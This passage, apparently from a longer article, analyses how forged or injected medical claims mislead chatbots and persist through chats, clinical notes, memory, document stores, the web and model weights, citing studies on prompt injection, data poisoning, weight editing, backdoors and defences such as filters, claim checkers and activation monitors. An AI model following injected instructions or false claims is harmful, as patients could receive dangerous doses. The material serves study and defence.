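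The researchers tested three small commercial models, running each scenario on each model three times with injected text and three times without. Software added the text to the simulated patient's message before it reached the model, so the patient was not responsible for it. In seven scenarios the text used the patient's details to make the treatment sound reasonable, and in the other five it cited invented meta-analyses or guidelines.

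Each conversation had six turns, and the injection came in turn 3. Lee and colleagues seem to count a message and its reply as separate turns, so the patient asks for treatment in turn 3, the model makes its main recommendation in turn 4, the patient asks about safety in turn 5, and the model gives follow-up advice in turn 6.

| Model | Unsafe advice at turn 4 | Unsafe advice at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
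| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Without an injection, the models rarely gave the unsafe recommendation at turn 4. The paper reports four such cases in 108 conversations in one place and one in another place. Its breakdown by level of harm also doesn't match its list of scenarios, so the overall figures are the safest to use.

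Turn 6 is only one exchange after turn 4, so 69.4% is the share that persisted after a single follow-up question. But that question was about safety, which gave the model an obvious chance to reconsider. If none of the 75 cases first appeared at turn 6, the models dropped 27 of their 102 unsafe recommendations when the patient asked, and Claude 3 Haiku accounts for 16 of those 27. In the example, asking whether 2,400 milligrams is really safe might therefore get the user a better answer, but not reliably.

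Some of the persistence may not be due to the injection. In the opioid scenarios, the models gave unsafe advice at turn 6 in 18 of 36 injected conversations, but they also made mildly inappropriate opioid recommendations in 10 of 36 conversations with no injection. The injected text contained both instructions and false evidence, so the study does not separate the effect of following the instructions from that of accepting the evidence.

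In October 2025 the researchers tested three flagship models on the thalidomide scenario, with five runs each. Code on the patient's side added hidden text only to the opening message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four. No model recommended it in the control runs. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as about 48%, so the test shows that these models could fail but gives only a rough idea of how often.

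The timing is more informative. For GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the injected content appeared in the first reply and in all four turns of the conversation. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it first appeared in turn 2 in three of the successful runs and in turn 3 in the fourth. If it then stayed until the end, it would have lasted three turns in three runs and two turns in one:

$$\frac{3+3+3+2}{4} = 2.75$$

Lee and colleagues report a mean of 2.8, so the false content seems never to have gone away in a successful run once it appeared. In Claude's one unsuccessful run, the content appeared and the model then corrected itself without help. Because the false content sometimes appeared late, a normal first reply doesn't show that a conversation hasn't been poisoned.

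These figures don't establish persistence rates for current medical chatbots, because all six models have newer successors and four turns is a short conversation.

### Truncation, summaries and new chats

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and longer contexts cost more, so some software drops the oldest messages from long chats. If the ibuprofen user's service keeps only the last six turns, the context at turn 10 contains turns 5 to 10. The forged notice is gone, and so is the correct limit from turn 1, but the replies in turns 5 and 9 still contain the 2,400 figure. Nothing left in the context shows where that figure came from. If the chatbot repeats the figure at least once every five turns, it will never drop out of the context.

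Current models can easily read ten ordinary turns, so truncation matters mainly in very long chats or in services that keep contexts short to save money.

Other software replaces old messages with a model-written summary. The summary might give the higher limit of 2,400 without mentioning that it came from an unconfirmed notice the user pasted in. That omission could matter a lot, because unsourced statements misled the models in MedMisBench far more often than claims attributed to a patient. A summary can also lose a correction. If the user admitted in turn 6 that the notice was a joke, the summary would have to include both the notice and the admission, or neither.

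Medical software has already lost a correction in this way. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes an example from a study of three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. In a mock consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace instead. One scribe's note recorded the thumb splint as applied. This was one product's error in one test with no attacker, but summarising a chat that contains a forged notice poses the same difficulty.

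Starting a new chat removes the notice from the context, so the model should give the ordinary limit again. The false fact can still do harm if it is copied from the old chat into text that a later chat loads or a person reads.

### Clinical notes and saved memory

A false fact can end up in several places that outlast a chat. It can get into some of them directly from a conversation, but an attacker usually needs some other kind of access to put it in the others.

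| Where the false fact is | Who it can mislead | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | The user in that chat | Starting a new chat |
| A clinical note | The clinician, and through them the patient | Correcting the record and any copies |
| Saved chatbot memory | The same user in later chats | Deleting the saved entry |
| A shared document store | Anyone whose question brings up the document | Removing the document and its copies |
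| The open web | Users of any service that finds the page | Taking down the page and anything that repeats it |
| The weights | Everyone who uses that model | Retraining, repairing or replacing the model |

Mindgard demonstrated the route through the clinical note. Doctronic's software writes a SOAP note when it refers a patient to a clinician, and the note becomes part of the patient's record. According to SC Media, the researchers got the chatbot to triple an OxyContin dose in such a note, which could then go to a clinician for approval. The news reports don't say that any clinician received it.

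A note outlasts the session because it is a separate document, and closing the chat doesn't change it. If the false dose appears under "plan", the clinician knows to check it because it is a proposal, but in the patient's history it looks like a dose the patient already takes. The clinician might then accept it unless they check it against pharmacy records. If the service looks up old notes at the start of a new chat, the dose returns to the model's context, this time as part of a medical record.

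Someone therefore has to correct both the record and any copies of the note sent elsewhere, such as to another clinic's system. But someone has to notice the error first, and the conversation that would explain it may no longer exist.

Saved memory works in a similar way, but the model reads it in a later chat. An entry noting that the user gets headaches and takes ibuprofen is useful. If it also lists her daily limit as 2,400 milligrams, the model may give her the wrong dose months later, in a chat that starts with a question about back pain. The entry probably won't mention the notice. The model could also give the wrong dose to a relative who uses the same account.

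To remove the false fact, a user might have to delete both the memory entry and the original conversation, because the entry is separate from the conversation and the service may also be able to search old chats. An anonymous visitor to Doctronic's chatbot may have no account to hold such an entry, and the news reports don't describe Mindgard using memory to carry a false fact from one chat to another. Lee and colleagues ended each test after one conversation, so their persistence figures don't cover memory.

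### Shared document stores

A false document in a store that the chatbot searches for every user can mislead people who have never seen a forged notice. Chatting doesn't normally add to this store, so an attacker would need permission to edit it, a way to get a document accepted, or a service that puts users' uploads where other people's searches can find them.

The Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark (*MPIB*), by a different team (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), compares attacks through a document with attacks through the user's message. Most of its 9,697 items are ordinary or ambiguous medical questions that check whether a model remains useful. In 644 items the attack is in the user's message, and in 582 it is in a document supplied as context, such as a poisoned guideline update.

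The benchmark measures how much harm an answer could do. A judge, itself a language model, rates each answer's severity from 0 to 4, which gives two measures:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr[\text{severity} \ge 2]$$

$$\text{clinical harm event rate} = \Pr[\text{severity} \ge 3]$$

The gap between them is the share of cases with a severity of exactly 2, which the researchers call moderate. The table shows results with no added defences for four of the 13 open models they tested, along with the mean for all 13.

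| Model | Message: success | Message: serious harm | Document: success | Document: serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| Meditron 70B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |
| Mean of all 13 | 88.6% | 79.9% | 66.3% | 28.0% |

Attacks through a document succeeded fairly often but led to serious harm much less often than attacks through a message. Lee, Jang and Choi explain that the message attacks made explicit demands, which tended to produce concrete decisions about treatment or dosing. The poisoned documents more often distorted how an answer framed or cited the evidence. The two kinds of attack also came from different sets of questions, one based on medical exams and the other on research papers, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference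 is due to the route.

The levels are uncertain too. The judge produced a readable verdict in only 72.8% of attacked cases across all the tests, including those with defences, and the researchers counted every unreadable verdict as unsafe. This is cautious for a safety benchmark, but some of the "serious harm" may just be badly formatted verdicts. When two other models judged the same answers, their verdicts on serious harm from documents matched the first judge's only 75.0% to 78.5% of the time. The tests also left out the current commercial models.

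Every document test starts with the poisoned document already in the context. In a working service, the search has to find it first:

$$P(\text{harm from the document}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

MPIB measures only the second factor. A forged page about ibuprofen might come up for nearly every question about ibuprofen but rarely for other questions.

A poisoned store can do more harm than a forged notice in one chat, despite the lower rate, because it can reach many patients. The notice affects one person, who may have written it. If a forged page came up for 1,000 patients and the 28.0% average held, 280 of them would get seriously harmful answers. They would have no reason to suspect anything, and starting a new chat wouldn't help, because the software would fetch the page again.

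Removing the page stops it from entering new contexts if the service also removes it from the search index and deletes any saved copies. Conversations that already quote it still contain the false text.

### The open web and the invented disease

If a chatbot searches the web, an attacker can plant a false fact by publishing it online, without breaking into a document store. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, which they blamed on blue light from screens. They published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no journal has reviewed), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in *Nature*. The preprints' lead author had a name that translates as "lying loser", and at least one of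 the preprints stated that it was entirely made up.

In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as a relatively rare condition, Google's Gemini said blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these replies answered questions that named the disease. Those are weaker evidence, because a model may describe an unfamiliar disease just because the question assumes it exists, as models did with made-up terms in Omar and colleagues' first study. Other replies answered questions about discoloured eyelids, and there the chatbot supplied the name itself.

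Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*) that the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions. They suggested bixonimania, the invented disease, only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens. A patient with sore eyes would probably have been diagnosed with a real condition first.

She designed the project partly to show students how web text becomes training data, but the chatbots' early replies probably came from live search. The first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024, and the chatbots were describing the disease in April. A developer is unlikely to have collected the post, trained a model on it and released that model within about six weeks. If the chatbots found the post through search, the false disease was only in their context. Later models may also have learned it in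 training, since the pages stayed online for a long time.

The false claim then appeared in a source that looked more reliable, a paper in the medical journal *Cureus* that cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made the chatbots treat the disease as more real, though she doesn't describe a test that isolates the effect. The journal's editor-in-chief retracted the paper in March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), gives three irrelevant references as grounds, including one to a fictitious disease, and records that the paper's authors disagree with the decision.

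Correcting a false fact on the web is slow because nobody controls all the copies. The preprint server has taken both papers down, but it can't remove the articles that cite them or undo any training that models may have done on them. Publishing new pages that correct the false fact can also help. After *Nature* published its story in April 2026, several chatbots began to give correct answers, probably because a search for bixonimania now mostly finds pages that call it a hoax. A forged dose for a little-known drug might never attract that much attention.

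### When the false fact is in the weights

A false fact in the weights affects the model even when the context is empty. Researchers have put medical falsehoods into weights in three ways.

One way is to poison the text a model first trains on. Alber and colleagues simulated this with the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. NYU Langone, where the research took place, reports that replacing as little as 0.001% of the data with medical misinformation significantly raised the risk of harmful output, and that standard medical tests did not identify the poisoned models. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% rise in harmful completions.

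In a training set of a trillion tokens, a share of 0.001% is ten million tokens, or about 50,000 notices of 200 tokens each. If a company did train on its users' chats, the training set would also contain a great many pages with the right limit for ibuprofen, so one pasted notice probably wouldn't change the model's answer.

A false fact can also outlast the session if someone edits the model's weights directly. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) changed about 1.1% of a model's weights, all in one layer. Their method treats the layer as a store of associations, such as between a drug and its maximum dose, and calculates a small change that links the drug to a false dose instead. They tested it on 1,025 false facts. The altered models also gave the false answer when the researchers reworded the question,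 and the models' general performance stayed the same.

They also asked unrelated questions mid-conversation and then returned to the original subject, and the false facts were still there. Lee and colleagues found persistence too, but their models could reread the injected text or the models' replies to it. An edited model would give the same false answer in a new chat, without any of that text.

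The third way is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with a malicious prompt, using real patient notes. The table shows how often GPT-4o made two kinds of recommendation.

| Version of GPT-4o | Recommended vaccination | Recommended a dangerous drug combination |
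|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.1% | 1.0% |
| Original, with a malicious prompt | 6.5% | 61.2% |
| Fine-tuned on sound answers | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned answers | 20.4% | 60.2% |

The two attacks produced similar advice, although one changed only the context and the other changed the weights. Someone who saw only the answers couldn't tell which had happened. Exam scores wouldn't have helped much either, because the model fine-tuned to discourage vaccination scored 78.9% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, while its clean counterpart scored 81.9%.

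Poisoned fine-tuning may leave traces in a model's weights. Yang and colleagues found that in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, more poisoned examples led to larger values in the weights that fine-tuning had added. Shrinking those values reduced one attack's success rate from 100% to 72%, but it worked less well against other attacks, so it isn't yet a reliable repair.

Estimates of how many poisoned examples an attacker needs vary. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* cites research in which 100 to 500 were enough, whatever the size of the dataset. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the effect kept growing as the poisoned share rose, in some tasks up to about three quarters. The two findings may be compatible, because the smaller figure is for backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only when a chosen trigger appears, and changing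 the advice that every patient gets is harder.

An engineer who finds a chatbot giving the wrong ibuprofen limit can narrow down the source by asking the same question in a new chat with saved memory and retrieval turned off. If the chatbot now gives 1,200, the false figure was in its earlier context, and turning memory and retrieval back on one at a time should show where. If it still gives 2,400, the next places to look are the system prompt and the weights. One correct answer doesn't rule out a backdoor, though, because the question may not contain the trigger.

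## Safeguards in the model and in the filters around it

A patient may act on a false dose before an engineer traces its source. Developers therefore also try to prevent forged notices from changing the model's answers. Training a model to prioritize the system prompt over the user's messages helps when the attack is a command, but a forged notice can make a false claim without commanding anything, so a safeguard against it has to address the claim itself.

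### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence or two in the prompt warning that some of the text may be false. This changes the context but not the model's weights. The warning doesn't identify the false claim, so the model still has to find it.

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested a warning on their 300 cases containing made-up medical details. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes it as a one-line reminder that the information might be inaccurate. The warning lowered the average error rate of six models from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model always pick the most likely next token, made no significant difference, presumably because accepting the made-up detail was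 already the most likely response.

A warning helped GPT-5 much more. In *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025), by Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on a made-up detail in 65% of runs, worse than GPT-4o, but a single warning in the prompt cut this to 7.67%. The newer model could apparently avoid this error, but usually didn't without the warning.

Medical Economics reports that the six-model test counted a response as free of error if it expressed doubt, flagged the detail or didn't mention it. The last criterion makes these error rates lenient, because a chatbot that ignored a forged notice without comment would give the right ibuprofen limit but might leave the user believing the notice.

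In MedMisBench, where a false sentence supports a wrong answer, a warning helped less. Zhou and colleagues tested one on 600 of their questions:

| Model | Attack success, no warning | Attack success, with warning | Accuracy on plain questions, no warning | Accuracy on plain questions, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 62.3% | 48.3% | 85.3% | 81.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium effort | 39.0% | 28.5% | 77.3% | 76.7% |
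| Qwen 3.6 27B | 67.5% | 57.4% | 47.7% | 49.7% |

The attack success rate fell by 10.1 to 14.0 points but remained between 28.5% and 57.4%. Gemini also lost almost four points on questions that contained nothing false. This drop may be partly due to chance, but a warning could plausibly make a model doubt true parts of a question.

The warning told the models to ignore added text that conflicted with the case or with accepted medical knowledge. This suits false claims about settled medicine, but a fabricated update, like a genuine one, describes a change in accepted knowledge. A model would ignore both if it followed the warning strictly and might accept both if it followed it loosely, as in Lai and Huang's test on news events, where a strong warning barely reduced o4-mini's acceptance of false passages about events after its training cutoff.

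Reminders also reduce obedience to dangerous orders, a related failure. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026), in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, gave 20 models unsafe clinical orders, some backed by authority or other social pressure. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that reminders to verify or escalate such orders lowered the share of harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% and helped 19 of the 20 models. The cases were multiple-choice, and the researchers say their rates don't estimate the risk in working clinical systems.

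The same study shows why one successful trial of a warning is weak evidence that the warning works. The researchers repeated their prompts in groups of ten runs, and all ten answers fell into the same category in 80.4% of the groups. Some of the remaining groups contained both safe and harmful choices.

### Searching for confirmation

A warning gives the model a reason to treat a notice as suspect but no way to check it. A search tool can add pages with newer information to the context.

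Zhou and colleagues tested search on the 93 questions that MedMisBench takes from Humanity's Last Exam. The software had the model plan its searches, open pages, check that the pages supported its answer, and cite them. With search, the attack success rate fell from 81.5% to 16.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 78.3% to 40.7% for the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The rates include few of these very hard questions, because the models seldom got them right even without the false sentence. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates work out at 22 of 27 questions without search and 5 of 31 with it. Flash-Lite's work out at 18 of 23 without search and 11 of 27 with it. Search clearly helped both models, but with so few questions, some of the gap between the two models could be luck.

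Another result suggests that the gap is at least partly real. When the context already included a true sentence for the right option and false ones for the rest, search barely changed Flash-Lite's rate (34.8% without it, 33.3% with it) but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 3.7% to zero. Flash-Lite already had the correct statement, so its difficulty was in choosing between conflicting statements, and more search results don't solve that.

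A fabricated update is harder to check than most of these false sentences. A search can refute a false claim about settled medicine by finding a reliable page with the right fact, but to refute the forged ibuprofen notice, that page must also be later than the supposed change. The current ibuprofen label would be enough, if the page makes clear that it is current.

Finding no announcement is also evidence, but its strength depends on how often the search would find a real one. Suppose a search of the regulator's own site would turn up a genuine change 95% of the time. An empty result then multiplies the odds that the change is real by

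$$\frac{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{change})}{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{no change})} = \frac{0.05}{1} = \frac{1}{20}$$

In the earlier example of a small guideline revision, a typed notice left odds of 1 to 10, or about 9%, that the revision was genuine. An empty search would reduce that to about 0.5% if the search finds nearly all genuine changes, but only to about 5% if it finds half of them. The model therefore needs at least a rough estimate of what share of genuine changes its search would find.

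The source a chatbot checks matters because a search can also find the forgery. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes systems that have many tools but often skip the regulator's own record and cite the first page a search returns. If a forger has put the false notice on a website, that page may be a copy of it, and the chatbot will treat the copy as independent confirmation.

DrugClaw, the system the paper proposes, links each answer to regulatory or peer-reviewed records. Restricting a search to such records would exclude most forged pages, but not all of them, since a medical journal published a paper that treated bixonimania, the invented eye disease, as real. The regulator's record is the better source for what a label says, because the regulator approves the label.

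### Filters that look for injected text

Another approach is to catch the forged notice before the model uses it. Many services already run an input filter, and some filters look specifically for prompt injection. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested several filters on medical cases and found that they mostly catch commands.

The researchers used 591 questions from American medical licensing exams and ended each case with an added passage supporting a randomly chosen wrong answer. Of the eight types of passage, two contained orders to the model and six used persuasion, such as an invented study or a note reporting what specialists had agreed. The researchers counted an attack as successful if a model that had answered correctly switched to the attacker's choice.

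A single model answered some of the cases, and teams of models answered others. The teams weren't consistently safer, even though their members could correct each other. With Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded in 52.2% of cases against a single model and 60.9% against MDAgents, a team system that assigns each case to one model or several depending on its difficulty. Every member of a team reads the same case, including the false passage, so the passage can mislead most of them at once.

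The table shows how two filters performed for MDAgents with Llama. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that scores text as injected or not, and a case it flags gets no answer. PromptArmor uses a language model to find and remove injected text.

| Type of injected passage | No filter | PromptGuard 2 | PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore the task | 99.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Invented journal study | 74.6% | 74.6% | 54.9% |
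| Note of expert consensus | 53.4% | 53.4% | 43.5% |
| Imitation of a decision-support alert | 34.7% | 34.7% | 21.4% |
| All eight types | 60.9% | 36.3% | 23.9% |

PromptGuard 2 stopped every attack that gave an order but did not change the success rate of any of the six persuasive types. PromptArmor did somewhat better, but it flagged none of the false texts from MedMisBench or the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark, which rely mainly on persuasion.

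A fabricated update is more like the invented study and the alert than the order. A stricter filter wouldn't solve this, because real medical records are full of assessments and recommendations. If it flagged every sentence advising a doctor, it would flag much of the record.

Defences that change how the model treats its input did no better. With MDAgents and Llama, a warning in the prompt left the attack's success rate almost unchanged, at 61.1%. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text, lowered it only to 54.7%, while accuracy on unattacked cases fell from 81.4% to 61.9%.

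### Asking about the claim separately

Sakib and colleagues then took the cases in which an attack had worked and asked the same model whether the patient's findings supported the added passage. The models rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of these cases, so they were usually able to reject it but hadn't done so when answering. Peng and colleagues found the same thing with general misinformation, which models could often identify but still relied on.

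The researchers built a defence on this that runs after the system has given its first answer. Their example is a newborn exposed to HIV. The correct treatment is a preventive drug, but an injected note citing expert consensus has led the system to recommend reassurance instead.

1. A small model labels each sentence of the record as an observation (a symptom, a measurement, a test result) or a judgement (a diagnosis, a recommendation, a general medical claim). The mother's test results are observations, and the false note is a judgement.
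2. A second model looks at whether any judgement supports the system's answer. If none does, the answer stands. Here the false note supports reassurance, so the process continues.
3. A checker, which isn't shown the system's answer, tests each judgement against the observations and its own medical knowledge. It rejects the false note but keeps a true statement that the newborn is at high risk.
4. The software deletes the rejected sentences and the system answers again. This time it recommends the drug.

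The first step stops the false note from counting as evidence for itself. Without this step, the consensus note succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases in a smaller test, compared with 10% for the full defence.

The defence reduced attack success from between 21.7% and 60.9% to between 3.7% and 7.4% across the five combinations of system and model. Accuracy on unattacked cases changed by no more than 0.4 points. For MDAgents with Llama, the invented study's success rate fell from 74.6% to 4.0%. The order to ignore the task still succeeded in 14.3% of cases, whereas PromptGuard 2 had stopped it in every case. A service could sensibly run both, using PromptGuard 2 to filter commands and the defence to check claims. The claim checks cost about $2 per 1,000 records.

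The defence was weaker on free-text answers, which are closer to what a chatbot writes. On the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark's poisoned documents, it cut the rate of harmful answers from 26.5% to 14.1% for MDAgents with Qwen. Attackers who adapt have beaten many published defences, and this one was also weaker against an attacker who could see each answer and rewrite the passage up to five times. That attacker succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence.

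### Would the check catch a false general rule?

In the newborn's case, the checker can use the mother's test results as evidence against the note. But a fabricated update usually concerns patients in general. The forged ibuprofen notice says that the limit has risen for everyone, and neither the user's headache nor her warfarin is evidence of whether it has, although the warfarin is a reason for her to avoid ibuprofen.

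The defence treats general medical claims as judgements, so the notice would probably reach the checker. With no useful observations, the checker would have to rely on the medical knowledge in its weights, which also has a cutoff.

The main difficulty is rules presented as newer than the checker's training, rather than rules that just contradict settled medicine. The defence reduced attack success on MedMisBench, which contains many invented rules, from between 25.5% and 36.1% to about 5% for MDAgents with Qwen. But those rules aren't presented as newer than the checker's training, and Sakib and colleagues didn't test any that are.

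The checker might accept the fabricated notice's claim that the limit for self-treatment has risen to 2,400 milligrams of ibuprofen a day, because doctors do sometimes prescribe that much for arthritis. It is more likely to reject the notice, because its instructions are to fail any claim that the observations and its medical knowledge don't justify. But it would then reject a genuine notice for the same reason.

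The checker is also instructed to judge each claim as if it had no stated source. This works well against forgeries that borrow a regulator's name, and it may account for much of the defence's success. But for a change made after the cutoff, an authenticated source is almost the only good evidence available, and this checker would disregard it. Sakib and colleagues suggest giving the checker access to trusted clinical sources, which would help with both the cutoff and the missing evidence.

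Using the defence in a chatbot would require other changes. The defence treats the question as trustworthy and the record as untrustworthy, but in a chat the user may type the notice and the question in one message. The chatbot's own earlier replies would need checking too, because they may repeat the false limit. The defence also accepts observations as given, so the checker will use a false laboratory result as evidence if a user or a forged record supplies one.

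### Reading the model's internal state

The safeguards described so far examine text that goes into or comes out of a model. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, looked for signs of an attack inside the model.

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each token. Unlike the weights, activations change with the context. The researchers used a *natural language autoencoder*, a pair of models trained together. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. More informative descriptions make the activation easier to rebuild, so training pushes the first model to write them.

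Hauke and colleagues gave the descriptions for every token of an answer to a separate judge, the language model GPT-OSS-120B. They also gave it the answer alone. The judge didn't see the original input in either case, so text in that input couldn't mislead it.

In one study, researchers attacked Gemma 3 27B by hiding instructions in 50 real hospital discharge summaries. One kind of attack told the model to leave out the patient's diagnoses and write something reassuring. The other told it to favour two particular drugs while appearing neutral. The instructions arrived either as a fake style guide or with forged role markers, which made them look like the developer's own.

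| Attack on Gemma 3 | Flagged from activations | Flagged from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omit diagnoses, style guide | 98% | 4% |
| Omit diagnoses, forged markers | 90% | 2% |
| Promote drugs, style guide | 78% | 24% |
| Promote drugs, forged markers | 14% | 0% |
| No attack, diagnosis task | 2% | 0% |
| No attack, drug task | 2% | 4% |

The 98% and 4% figures come from the same 50 cases. An answer that leaves out a cancer reads like an ordinary reassuring summary. Two doctors who reviewed a sample of the answers flagged almost none of the omissions either. The descriptions of the activations, by contrast, mentioned reassurance and positive summarising.

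The method largely failed on the drug attack with forged markers, which was also the most effective attack in text. Gemma recommended the promoted blood pressure drug, nifedipine, in all 50 cases, and the judge flagged only seven. This attack may be avoidable, because a well-built service blocks forged markers. But with Llama 3.3 70B, detection of the drug attack was poor even with the style guide. The judge flagged 34% of those cases and 12% of those with forged markers, which was no higher than its rate with no attack. Detection of the omission attacks was almost unchanged with Llama, at 98% and 100%.

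The drug attack is the closer comparison for a forged dose, since the chatbot gives specific, plausible advice that is wrong. But that attack included an instruction to hide something, while a model that has accepted the forged ibuprofen notice is answering a dosing question as it usually would, with the wrong number and nothing to hide. Its activations may look much as they would if the notice were real. The judge's instructions also don't include ordinary false facts among the kinds of manipulation to look for.

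A second experiment also casts doubt on using activations as an alarm. The researchers gave Gemma 20 plainly unsafe medical requests, and it refused 14 and complied with six. While the model was still reading, signs of concern appeared in its activations for 11 of the 14 requests it refused and for none of 20 harmless questions, but they also appeared for the six it complied with. A forged notice would probably produce weaker signs, because asking for a dose is not plainly unsafe.

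The monitor also takes a lot of computation, because it has to describe the activations for every token of the answer. It needs access to those activations, which a company that rents its model from another developer normally doesn't have. The descriptions may partly reflect the describing model's training instead of what is in the activations. Nobody has yet tested the method against attacks designed to evade it, which Hauke and colleagues call the strongest test still outstanding.

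### The cost of false alarms

When attacks are rare, even a monitor with a low false alarm rate can flag far more harmless conversations than attacks. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains an injection, and a monitor catches 98% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch 98 of the 100 attacks but flag about 2,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in 21 would be correct. If each flag blocked the answer, the monitor would obstruct patients more than it protected them, so a flag would have to trigger something milder, such as a further check.

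Genuine updates are a harder problem, because they resemble the attack. Sakib and colleagues came closest to measuring this by adding true notes to their cases, written in the same style as the false ones but supporting the right answer:

| MDAgents with Qwen | No note | True note | True note, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing exam questions | 89% | 98% | 93% |
| Hardest MedMisBench questions | 37% | 83% | 52% |

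On the hardest questions, the true notes raised accuracy by 46 points, and the defence removed 31 of those points. The defence made most of its mistakes on questions that the system couldn't answer without the note, where new information is most useful. Questions about a genuine change after the training cutoff would usually be of this kind.

Whether this cost is acceptable depends on how many notices are genuine and on how much harm each mistake does. Let $g$ be the share of notices that are genuine, $a$ the share of forged notices that the check removes, and $b$ the share of genuine ones it removes. If accepting a forgery does harm $H_f$ and missing a genuine update does harm $H_g$, the check is worth using when

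$$(1-g)\,a\,H_f > g\,b\,H_g$$

Sakib and colleagues' checker rejected false passages in about 87% of cases. The loss of 31 points out of 46 puts $b$ at roughly 67%. If nine notices in ten were genuine, accepting a forgery would have to be about seven times as harmful as missing a genuine update for the check to be worthwhile. That could easily be true of a tripled opioid dose but is much less likely for a small guideline change, so a service might reasonably apply the check to only some claims.

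Accepting notices that make treatment more cautious and questioning only those that loosen it would have stopped the tripled OxyContin dose, but not the false suspension of COVID-19 vaccines, which looks cautious even though it could leave people unprotected. This rule would also have delayed the real removal of warnings from hormone therapy.

Ignoring genuine updates can also be dangerous. Khan (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, wrote 103 multiple-choice questions whose formerly correct answers are drugs that regulators have since banned or withdrawn. Relying only on their training, all the models Khan tested consistently chose these drugs. A user who pasted in a true withdrawal notice would be correcting a dangerous mistake, but a strict checker with equally outdated training might delete the notice.

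Khan's remedy was a separate safety audit with access to current regulatory data, which intercepted dangerous answers even when the model's training favoured the banned drug. Such an audit can check a surprising notice against information newer than the model's training cutoff. Neither a warning nor a second model trained on the same data provides that information.

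## Safeguards outside the model

Even a checker with current regulatory data will sometimes miss a false claim, so a medical service also needs to limit what its model can do after accepting one. The service can let the model propose actions while ordinary software decides which to allow, using records that the conversation can't change.

Let $c$ be the conversation and $r$ the trusted records, such as the patient's pharmacy history and the list of approved drugs. The model proposes an action $m(c, r)$, and ordinary code works out the permitted actions $A(r)$ from the records alone. Then

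$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} m(c, r) & \text{if } m(c, r) \in A(r) \\ \text{refer to a doctor} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a refill, the permitted set $A(r)$ might contain only two actions: renewing the drug at its recorded dose and declining to renew it. A forged notice is part of the context $c$, so it can change the model's proposal but can't add a higher dose to $A(r)$.

A forged notice can still lead the model to choose the wrong permitted action. Suppose the headache patient, who takes warfarin, asks to renew an old ibuprofen prescription, and a forged notice has caused the model to treat the two drugs as safe together. Renewing at the old dose could cause a serious bleed, and the code will allow the renewal unless it also checks for drug interactions.

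### A refill request in Utah

Doctronic's signed agreement with the Utah Department of Commerce describes several checks outside the model for the company's refill pilot. Doctronic wrote most of the steps, in a proposal that the agreement makes binding. The agreement shows what the company promised, but not whether the software does it.

| Step | What happens | Source of the description |
|---|---|---|
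| Identity | An outside identity service confirms who the patient is | Agreement |
| Existing prescription | The patient uploads a photo of the label or bottle, and software reads the name, drug and dose | Agreement |
| Latest prescription | Software queries Surescripts, a national prescription network, and refers the case if it finds a newer prescription | Agreement |
| Drug list | The AI may renew only listed drugs, none of them controlled substances | Agreement |
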